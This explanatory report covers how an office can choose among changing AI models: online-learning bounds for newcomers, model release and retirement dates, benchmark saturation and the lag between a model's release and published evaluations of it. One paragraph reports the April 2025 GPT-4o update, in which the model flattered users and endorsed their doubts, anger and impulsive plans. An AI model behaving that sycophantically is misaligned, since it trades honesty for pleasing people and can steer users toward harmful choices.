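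The method has to give each new model a starting weight. An empty record contains no mistakes, so it would look perfect beside the record of a good model that has worked for months. Mourtada and Maillard avoid this by treating a new model as if it had made the same forecasts as the office's weighted average before it arrived. It then starts with the same total loss as the office, and only its later forecasts can raise or lower its standing.

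Mourtada and Maillard compare the office with schedules of "fresh experts", which switch k times and always to a model that has just arrived. The regret is at most

(1/η) × ((k + 1) ln m + (k + 1) ln T)

where m is the largest number of models that arrive at the same time. The number η depends on how the office measures losses, and is ½ for the squared error of forecasts between 0 and 1. If models arrive one at a time, ln m is zero. For 12 switches in 100,000 tasks, the bound is then about 300, or 0.3% of the largest possible loss per task. The total number of newcomers doesn't appear in the formula, so a hundred useless models arriving one by one would not raise it. Switching back to an older model is also possible, but adds about twice as much to the bound as switching to a new one.

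This low figure depends on running and grading every model on every claim. It also depends on a smooth measure of loss, such as squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to replies graded only as right or wrong.

### A limited number of places

Companies that run AI models can also use only a limited number at once. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, allows 32 standard deployments per resource by default (Li and Li, 2025, *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*). An office whose staff have to set up and check each model might manage three. To try a new one, it may have to drop a model it knows is reliable.

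Li and Li's algorithm, StageRoute, divides T tasks into K stages of equal length (K now stands for the number of stages, not of models). It makes decisions at two levels:

1. At the start of each stage, it chooses up to M_max models to deploy. It rates each model by an optimistic estimate of its quality and price, subject to a budget and to limits on how much work each model can take. A model with few results gets a wide margin for uncertainty, so a newcomer looks nearly perfect and very cheap, and soon gets a place.
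2. During the stage, it divides the tasks among the deployed models, again using optimistic estimates, and updates these after every result. It can't deploy another model until the next stage.

*OrcaRouter* (2026), which describes a router designed for commercial use, has a similar structure. The router's pool of models can change only between intervals.

Li and Li prove that the regret of StageRoute is at most of order

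√(M_max · K · T) + N · T/(M_max · K)

where N is the number of models that arrive, and the first term leaves out a logarithmic factor. The first term comes from learning which of the deployed models to use. It has the same form as the earlier bound for a changing best model, with stages in place of stretches. This is probably too pessimistic, because the proof bounds each stage separately, while the algorithm keeps its records from one stage to the next.

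The second term comes from waiting for a place. Giving each of N models one turn takes N/M_max stages of T/K tasks each. During that time the best model may still be waiting, and the bound allows for a loss of up to 1 on every task. With 12 newcomers and three places, this takes four stages. If the office updates its models 12 times a year, four stages are a third of the year, so the second term is 0.33 per task. With 120 updates, it is 0.033. For 100,000 tasks, dropping constants and logarithms, the two terms are:

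| Updates (K) | Learning which deployed model to use | Waiting for a place | Sum per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 120 | 0.06 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| 1,200 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.19 |

The waiting term is a very cautious estimate. It uses a loss of 1 per task, which would occur only if the missing model got everything right and the deployed ones got everything wrong. If the missing model is only five percentage points better, 0.33 becomes 0.017 and 0.033 becomes 0.0017. The term is also based on many untried models waiting for places. But if the twelve models arrive one a month, an office with three places and monthly updates can try each of them at the first update after its release.

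In another respect, the formula is too favourable to rare updates. Li and Li compare StageRoute with the best choice among the models available at the start of each stage, so a model released the day after an update doesn't count until the next update. With monthly updates, the office waits half a month on average before it can use a new model, and the regret doesn't include the loss from this delay.

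### Why the loss cannot fall below T^(2/3)

With about T^(1/3) updates and at least about N^(2/3) places, the bound for StageRoute becomes N^(1/3) T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Li and Li prove that no method can improve on the T^(2/3) growth, even if it can redeploy after every task and run all the models at once.

Their proof uses the same kind of example as the lower limit for gradual drift, in which one model is slightly better than the rest and the best model changes before the office can reliably identify it. Li and Li divide the work into about T^(1/3) such periods and raise the quality of all models from one period to the next by the best model's lead. The ordinary models of each new period are then as good as the best model of the previous one. An office that has found the best model gains nothing by keeping it, because any newcomer would do as well, and its records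 don't help it find the new best model. With M models in each period, the regret is of order M^(1/3) T^(2/3), which for five models and 100,000 tasks is 3.7% per task, the same as in the drift example. The general rise in quality makes the example more realistic, but the loss comes from the gap between the models within each period.

With a regret of order T^(2/3), the loss per task falls toward zero as T grows, whereas in the mortal bandit model it never reaches zero. The results differ because Li and Li's formula treats the number of newcomers as fixed. If a new model arrives every L tasks, then N = T/L, and the bound N^(1/3) T^(2/3) becomes T/L^(1/3), which is a constant loss of 1/L^(1/3) per task. For one newcomer every 10,000 tasks, this is about 4.6%, if the office has enough places. Chakrabarti and colleagues' formula gives about 1% for a lifetime of 10,000 tasks, but it assumes that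 one trial reveals a model's quality.

### Simulations with language models

Li and Li tested StageRoute on RouterBench, a dataset with the scores and prices of 11 older language models on 36,497 questions in English and Chinese. The simulation began with five models and added another every 5,000 questions, in order of release. StageRoute could deploy five models at a time and update them every 1,000 questions. It tried each new model briefly and soon settled on nearly the same models as an oracle given every model's average score and price. Its regret grew much more slowly than that of a rule that deployed the models with the best ratio of estimated quality to price, or of random deployment, which also overspent its budget. Of the update intervals Li and Li tried, 1,000 questions gave the lowest regret.

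Only two of the six newcomers in this test had a higher average score than every earlier model. In a second simulation with 15 more recent models, four of the ten newcomers did. An office that always switched to the newest model would therefore often have switched to a worse one, although some lower-scoring newcomers were much cheaper.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) measured how quickly a router can adopt a new model. The router first learned to divide requests among three models. Taberner-Miller then added a fourth, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no record, and made the router send it 20 requests before choosing freely. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs. When the new model was bad, the router rejected it every time. Only about 1% of the requests in this phase went to trying it out.

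An office should expect slower progress than in the two studies, where the scores already existed and no one had to grade answers or wait for feedback. Taberner-Miller also used detailed scores from an AI judge, which carry more information than right-or-wrong results. Twenty right-or-wrong results would be far too few to detect a difference of five points.

### How AI models differ from the assumptions

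Most of these results treat new models as unrelated to earlier ones. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* calls this kind of assumption too coarse for language models, which often share training data, alignment methods and architectures. In *RouteProfile*, Xu, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether public information can replace a missing record. They profiled eight models using published benchmark scores and other public details, then used the profiles to choose a model for each of 600 questions. Adding the model's family to its benchmark scores raised the average score with all three methods they tried, in one case from 0.500 to 0.551. The best profiles, which also included the benchmarks' subject areas, reached 0.613, compared with 0.547 for the best single model and 0.508 for random choice. Each result comes from a single run, and with 600 questions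 chance alone can shift an average by about 0.02, so the smaller differences may not be real.

If such information is reliable, an office can rule out some new models without a trial, and the formulas overstate its learning cost. But the information is hard to use well. When Xu and colleagues added a new model to routers trained on seven others, the share of all questions that the new model received and answered correctly ranged from zero to 41%, depending on the method. If a router wrongly ignores a new model, it never builds up a record that could correct the mistake. A new model may also behave differently from its predecessor in the same family.

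The mortal bandit formula also assumes that the office knows how quality varies among newcomers and that this never changes. Both assumptions make the loss look smaller than it is. With a lifetime of 100 tasks and evenly spread quality, only one newcomer in eleven passes the best threshold. An office that has seen a dozen models has probably seen about one that good, so it can only guess where the threshold should be. If newcomers keep improving, DETOPT also holds on to its models for too long, and an old threshold becomes too easy to pass. If newcomers improve steadily by five points while the office keeps the same model, that model falls behind by an extra 2.5 points on average over that period, far more than the 0.15 points in the table for a lifetime of 10,000 tasks. One of the methods of Tracà and colleagues may make the opposite error and pass over a good new model, because it starts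 each newcomer at the average performance of past options, which is too low if quality is rising.

Finally, the formula assumes that the office can always find another untried model. Suppose it has only eight to choose from, again with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the best of them has a quality of 0.89, and in 47% of cases none passes the threshold of 0.91, so DETOPT would reject all eight. A limited supply lowers the quality that the office can reach, but it also lowers the regret, because regret is measured against the best available model rather than a perfect one. If each model lasts 100 tasks on average and one trial reveals its quality, the office can try every replacement once and otherwise use the best model it has. Its regret is then about 3 points per hundred tasks, compared with 9 points below a perfect model when the supply is unlimited.

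## Do records build up before models are replaced?

The formulas for newcomers all depend on a model's lifetime. Suppose the office grades 50 claim replies a week, which gives it 1,300 results in six months. By the earlier calculation, it needs about 1,360 results, half from each model, to tell a model that gets 90% of claims right from one that gets 85%. If both models are withdrawn after six months, the office will still need about another week of results to tell them apart.

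Real models last from a few weeks to well over a year. Usually a model is replaced when its developer releases a better one, and the old one stays available for a while. Sometimes a model becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality. A developer can also change the model behind a name that customers keep using, so the office's record mixes results from different systems.

### How often new models arrive

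The table below gives the intervals between main models at three developers. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and the equivalent notes from Google. Anthropic's dates before April 2026 come from its launch announcements. The last Gemini date comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and the date of GPT-6.2 Astra comes from endoflife.date, a website that tracks software releases.

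| Line of models | First and last release | Days between releases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | May 2025, September 2026 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 70 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra | August 2025, November 2026 | 98, 28, 84, 50, 76, 56, 75 | 67 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash, 4 Hydrogen | June 2025, November 2026 | 183, 153, 63, 23, 20, 71 | 86 |

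Anthropic and OpenAI released a main model about every ten weeks, and Google about every twelve. In ten weeks the office grades 500 replies, just over a third of the number its comparison needs. Anthropic has also sped up, with the time between Opus releases averaging 86 days over the first three intervals and 57 days over the last four.

The best available model can change faster than this, because developers maintain several model lines at once. On May 28, 2026, Anthropic introduced Opus 4.8 as its most capable model. Twelve days later it released Fable 5, the first model in a more capable line, and by November it had released two more Fable models.

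### How long old models remain available

The office doesn't have to switch models as soon as a new one is released. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its general models and three months for specialised ones, but sometimes gives only two weeks for previews.

| Model | Released | Unavailable from | Weeks | Results at 50 a week |
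|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 | 400 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 (planned) | 9 | 450 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | November 18, 2025 | March 9, 2026 | 16 | 800 |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | August 7, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 27 | 1,350 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 52 | 2,600 |
| Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 56 | 2,800 |
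| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | January 22, 2027 (planned) | 61 | 3,050 |
| GPT-5 for developers | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 70 | 3,500 |
| GPT-5.1 for developers | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 (planned) | 72 | 3,600 |

The Anthropic and OpenAI models examined here that customers reach through a programming interface all last at least a year, which is more than enough time to collect 1,360 results. Models are replaced sooner in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-5's removal from ChatGPT for 27 weeks after its release, and did not change the programming interface at that time. An office whose staff paste claims into ChatGPT would have had almost exactly enough results on the day GPT-5 was removed. OpenAI had earlier removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after some subscribers asked for more time to move their work.

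The shortest lifetimes in the table are Google's. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price due to last until the end of 2026, but within eight weeks it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices, shows the same happening to Gemini 4 Argon nine weeks after launch. These cases are probably not typical, since only the shortest-lived models launched in 2026 can have been replaced already. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep Opus 5.5 until at least September 22, 2027. The replacement date can also depend on the seller. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on its platform for businesses.

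A model can become unavailable without a successor, as Fable 5 did. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released the model on June 9, 2026, and that three days later the US government imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. An office that had switched to Fable 5 on the first day would have had about 20 graded results when access stopped, and could not have used them for 19 days. A notice period does not protect against a sudden suspension, so the office needs a second model that it already knows well enough to use.

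A complete record can also come too late to be useful. By the time OpenAI removes GPT-5 from its programming interface, it will have released seven newer main models. An office still comparing GPT-5 with a rival of the same age may get a clear answer about two models it would no longer choose.

Once a model is no longer available, the office can't add to its record either. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, though they can apply for continued access. AI companies also close the tools customers use to keep records. OpenAI has set November 30, 2026 as the closing date for its service that runs customers' own tests. In August, Anthropic closed an older tool after giving customers a chance to export their saved tests, which did not work in the new version.

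### When the model changes but the name does not

Because of Google's rerouting, an office can keep requesting Gemini 3.7 Flash and receive answers from 3.8 Flash. Unless somebody reads the notices, the office will add the new model's results to the old model's record. A date in the name doesn't always prevent this. In April 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with March 25 in its name, and on May 6 it pointed that name to a newer version.

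Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI released five successive versions under that name between May 5 and October 7, 2026, one about every 39 days, and advises businesses to build on other models. Corrections can also change a model after its release. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made them worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. If the office's claims include photographs of damaged cars, its results from the first three days measure the system before the fix.

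The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025. OpenAI changed the model in ChatGPT without changing its name, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The checks before release included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. An office grading 50 replies a week would have seen about 20 from the faulty version. If it graded only factual accuracy, it could have missed the problem however many replies it graded, because a flattering letter to a claimant can still be accurate.

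Two years earlier, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had measured such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by putting the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to guessing, while GPT-3.5 got better at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. These marks have little to do with programming ability, but they would break software that expected plain code.

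Suppose the office has a long record for a model at 90%, and an unannounced update lowers the figure to 85%. The office needs about 315 new results to detect the drop at the usual standards (95% confidence and 80% power), and collecting them takes a little over six weeks. A name like "chat-latest" would typically point to the next version before then.

### When a record is ready in time

How long a comparison takes depends on how many replies the office grades and how far apart the two models are. The column headings give the total number of results needed for both models:

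| Graded results per week | 90% or 80% right (390) | 90% or 85% right (1,360) | 90% or 88% right (7,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 weeks | 136 weeks | 770 weeks |
| 50 | 8 weeks | 27 weeks | 154 weeks |
| 200 | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 1,000 | Under 1 week | 1.4 weeks | 8 weeks |

At 50 results a week, the office can detect a ten-point gap just before a model like Gemini 3.7 Flash is replaced. It can detect a five-point gap within the lifetime of any of the Anthropic models above, but detecting a two-point gap would take twice as long as any model in the table lasts. At ten results a week, detecting even a five-point gap takes more than two and a half years. Giving both models the same claims can roughly halve these times, for example from 27 weeks to 14.

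An office that doesn't need proof can stop earlier and use the model that is ahead. After ten weeks, with 250 results for each model, the 90% model is ahead of the 85% one about 95% of the time. If the gap is two points, the better model is ahead about 76% of the time. Compared with always using the better model, choosing the one that is ahead leads to about 0.2 extra failures per hundred claims on average in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

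Stopping the test early often leads to fewer failures overall. Suppose the office handles 500 claims a week, splits them equally between two models, and grades 50 of them. The models' failure rates differ by five percentage points, and both models last a year. If the office waits for 1,360 graded results, it has about 340 more failures over the year than if it had used the better model throughout, nearly all of them during the test. If it stops after ten weeks and uses the leader, it has about 125 extra failures during the test and can expect about 47 afterwards, or roughly 170 in total.

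A short trial is useful even when models last only eight weeks. If the same office picked one of the two models by tossing a coin, it could expect 100 extra failures over the eight weeks. If it instead chose after a two-week trial with 50 results per model, it would pick the wrong one 22% of the time, but the expected number of extra failures, including those during the trial, would fall to about 59.

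The office can more quickly compare a model with staff whose accuracy it already knows. If the staff get 90% of claims right and the model gets 95%, the office needs about 240 graded results, or five weeks of grading, to detect the difference with 95% confidence and 80% power.

### How quickly public tests stop separating models

An office that can't grade enough replies itself can look at published test scores, but tests also become outdated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), a study from the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, defines a test as *saturated* when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level that anyone can reach in practice. If the scores bunch together well below that level, the study calls this *stagnation*, which a new kind of model may end.

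The index compares the spread of scores among the leading models with the uncertainty in measuring them. For example, if two models score 96% and 95% on a test of 500 questions, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points (treating the two sets of results as independent). The one-point gap is smaller than that standard error, so the ranking is little evidence that the first model is better.

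Akhtar and Reuel applied the index to 60 text-based tests from major developers' technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them (48%). Tests with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, and open-ended tests lasted no better than multiple-choice ones, so these usual safeguards had not helped. Multilingual tests were less saturated only because they were newer. After the researchers allowed for a test's age, its popularity made no significant difference. The index relies on public leaderboards, which may be incomplete, and the sample covers only tests that developers chose to report, so the 48% figure may not hold for tests in general.

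ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast scores can rise. It consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

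The test can no longer show any improvement on the adapted setup, but it still separates models on the standard one. Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), nearly nine points more than Astra. Changing the setup, however, moved Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the gap between the two models. An office that runs a model with its own instructions and software is using a third setup, which neither score measures directly.

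Saturation matters less when the test consists of the office's own claims. If two models get 99% and 98% of a fair sample right, the office needs about 2,300 results from each to tell them apart, but picking the worse model adds only one error per hundred claims. Two models that both answer nearly every question on a saturated public test, however, may still differ widely on harder work.

### Which tests developers choose to report

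Comparing an old model with a new one also requires scores from the same test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 different tests that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these tests, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. More than a quarter of the tests had come out in 2025, so older models' announcements could not have included them.

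The most frequently highlighted test, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most frequent test appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose the tests for each announcement independently of other announcements, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and the tenth most frequent test about 6% of the time.

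Developers also disagree about what the same test measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic ability, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. An office that compares two models' headline scores for "reasoning" may therefore be comparing results on different tests.

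Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents that often accompany them, so some missing scores may exist elsewhere. They also had only one year of data, so they could not measure whether developers change their selection of tests faster than before. Missing scores matter most to an office with few graded results of its own, because much of what it knows about a new model comes from the tests developers choose.

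## How old is the published evidence about AI systems?

An office with few graded results of its own can also use independent research. Academic researchers choose their own tests and usually have no model to sell, but their work takes time. The *evaluation lag* is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. From August to October 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford tested whether it helped people make medical decisions. Their study appeared in February 2026, 21 months after the model's release.

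Three audits from 2026 looked at how common such delays are. One measured how much weaker the tested models were than the best available, and the other two measured the models' age.

### How far the tested models are behind

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a language model to identify from each abstract which models the paper had tested, and coded a sample themselves as a check.

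They then compared the most capable model in each paper with the most capable one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Different models are tested on different benchmarks, so Epoch estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so that a model doesn't look weak merely because its benchmarks were harder. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, which means that only the differences between scores are meaningful. Successive generations of the same model line are about 12 points apart, and the highest score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026.

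Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap between the models tested and the best models for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about ten months of progress by the best models. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, so researchers were moving to better models, but only about two thirds as fast as the best models were improving.

Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, the median gap was only 3.52 points. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because an earlier test date means a comparison with weaker rivals:

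| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Assuming a one-year delay gives nearly the same median as the papers with known test dates, so the usual delay may be closer to a year than to six months. But the papers with known test dates are an unusual group. The researchers could read the full text of only about a quarter of all papers, and among those, 28% of the medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of the programming papers. The lower median may not hold for the other papers.

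The higher median also depends on a guess about papers that say only "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor treated them as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early version. If all of these papers had used the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median would fall to 2.21 points. The researchers found 189 such papers whose full text named the model, and 119 of them had used a more capable one than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The true median is probably between the two figures. The gap was positive and growing under every assumption they tried, so its existence is much better established than its size.

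Better models come out while a paper is under review, so an office reading the new paper faces a larger gap than the researchers did when they ran their tests. The first row of the table comes closest to the office's position on the day of publication, with a gap of almost 15 points, or about 14 months of progress.

Some of the gap arises because researchers often test the cheaper of two models released at about the same time, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. An office that plans to use the cheaper model may learn more from such a paper than from one about the best model. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their comparison using only affordable models but did not.

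### The age of models in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the age of the evidence directly in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. In 5,775 of these, the title or abstract named a model whose release they could date. The mean evaluation lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026.

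Part of this rise was unavoidable. If a developer stops updating a family of models, the family gets one quarter older every quarter, so the lag grows even if researchers' habits stay the same. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured this effect by holding each family's share of the studies at its 2023 level and letting only the average lag within each family change as it really did. The mean lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the move to newer families cancelled 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753).

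Randomised trials, the most rigorous kind of study in the collection, tested older models than any other experimental design. Of the 84 trials, 58 named a model. The median model age was 21 months in trials and three months in preprints (papers posted before peer review). No model in the earlier table of lifetimes stays available for 21 months, so a typical trial of one of those models would appear after the model was withdrawn.

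Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag in trials to the choice of model rather than to the time that trials take. Of the trials, 62% tested families with no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. The other 22 trials tested current families, and their lag was almost the same as in other kinds of study (a difference of 0.02 quarters, 95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55).

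We can't reliably tell from this evidence whether studies used older models because researchers chose them or because the studies took a long time. The researchers dated each study by the latest release in the model's family before publication, regardless of which version the study used. For current families, slow and fast studies therefore look alike. A trial that spent two years on an early version of GPT-4 gets the same lag as a GPT-4 preprint that appeared in the same quarter. The 62% figure is also ambiguous, because a trial that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was using a current model at the time. The researchers also counted "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 as one family, so some of these trials may have used a newer model without naming it in the abstract.

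The time the Oxford study took added far more to the age of its evidence than the choice of model did. GPT-4o was three months old when testing began, and nearly 16 of the 21 months passed after the last participant had finished. Choosing a newer model could have saved three months at most.

### Dated measurements and claims about the present

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model tested in each study had a median age of 281 days at publication, about nine months. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the tested models. Only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor.

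Iacono picked the studies for variety and was the only person who coded them, with help from an AI model, so these figures may not hold for research in general. A recent preprint can contain old evidence. Three of the preprints appeared on the same day in July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

A model's age matters only if the conclusion depends on it. Iacono separates a model's age from *claim currency*, the audit's term for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models have changed. Suppose GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024. That result will always be true of GPT-4o at that date, but "language models score 68%" is a claim about a changing group of systems and can become false even if the experiment was flawless. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models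 in general, and the share is rising.

### How three models became "AI"

The Oxford study shows how this happens. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

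When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, and named a relevant condition less often.

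In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, often because people had left out important symptoms. Many participants who received a correct suggestion did not include it in their answer.

Bean and colleagues named the three models in their abstract and concluded that none of the tested models was ready for direct patient care. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), named none of the three and quoted Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, as saying that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Reuters (2026) opened its report with "Asking AI about medical symptoms does not help patients make better decisions" and named the models further down. Both made general statements about AI in February 2026 from a result about three models in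 the autumn of 2024.

Critics objected that the models were out of date. According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose noted that the study covered only those three models. By then, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the tested model and that its current models answered health questions much better. They were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

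The models' age limits what the study can show about current systems, but it isn't evidence that current systems would do better. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit. Working alone, the tested models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so better medical knowledge could raise that rate by only about five points. The rate was about 26 points lower in participants' conversations with the models, and at least another 34 points lower in participants' answers because they left out correct suggestions.

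OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions is therefore more relevant than its claims about accuracy, since these questions could bring out symptoms that people forget to mention. But more questions might not help people pick out a correct suggestion, which was the larger problem. The figure measures how the models behave, and only a new trial could show whether people make better decisions with them. It also comes from the company's own data. The law professor Julia Powles told Axios that, without peer-reviewed studies, the only checks on AI systems are internal to the companies that build them.

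A newer product can also have serious faults. In *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, Pye (2026) reported on the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January. The service failed to direct users to seek medical attention in more than half of emergency cases. This was a different kind of test, so it doesn't settle whether the Oxford result still holds, but it shows that a newer release date is not enough reason to dismiss an older warning.

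### Which findings last

Iacono expects scores, rankings and statements about what AI cannot do to go out of date fastest. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, although it used different prompts and tools for the two models. Refusals, speed and price can change whenever a company alters its product, even if the underlying model stays the same. Patterns of error are harder to predict, because a model may make the same kinds of mistakes but less often. Findings about people, such as how much they trust advice or what they learn from it, often last longer, though they depend partly on the model. No one has tested this classification against a large set of repeated studies.

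By this reasoning, some of the Oxford study's findings will go out of date much sooner than others. The 56.3% accuracy in choosing an action was measured on three models from 2024, so an office should not use it to judge a current one. The finding that people leave out important symptoms will probably hold for longer because it is partly about people, although a model that asks good questions could make those omissions matter less.

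The study also tested two common substitutes for trials with real people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. When language models played the patients, they did better than real participants, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Stronger models may narrow these differences, but researchers would have to test people again to find out, because a higher exam score would not be enough evidence.

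### How old evidence distorts trust

Suppose a new paper reports that language models handle 80% of insurance claims correctly, based on tests from two years ago. An office whose staff get 90% right therefore keeps all 500 of its weekly claims with them. If a current model would get 95% right, the office mishandles 25 more claims a week than it would by using the model. Because the model handles none of the claims, the office gets no results that could reveal the mistake.

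Old evidence can also make an office trust a model too much. A favourable study may describe a version that the developer has since changed, as OpenAI did with an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. The study may also have tested the strongest model with carefully written instructions, while the office uses a cheaper one with a short prompt. An office that has seen many outdated criticisms may start to ignore all criticism of older models, including warnings about faults that persist.

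When a study underestimates what current models can do, readers usually trust those models too little, but if the ability is dangerous, they may trust them too much. If a study finds that a model is too weak to break into a computer network, for example, readers may feel safe with a later model that can do it. Regulators who rely on older tests face the same problem.

Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). An office therefore can't correct for old evidence by simply assuming that AI is better than the literature suggests.

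### Reporting the version and the date

Readers can allow for a study's age only if they know which model the researchers tested, when, and with what settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine gave a test date. Of the papers examined in full that tested a model able to reason at length before answering, 21.2% made clear whether extended reasoning was on.

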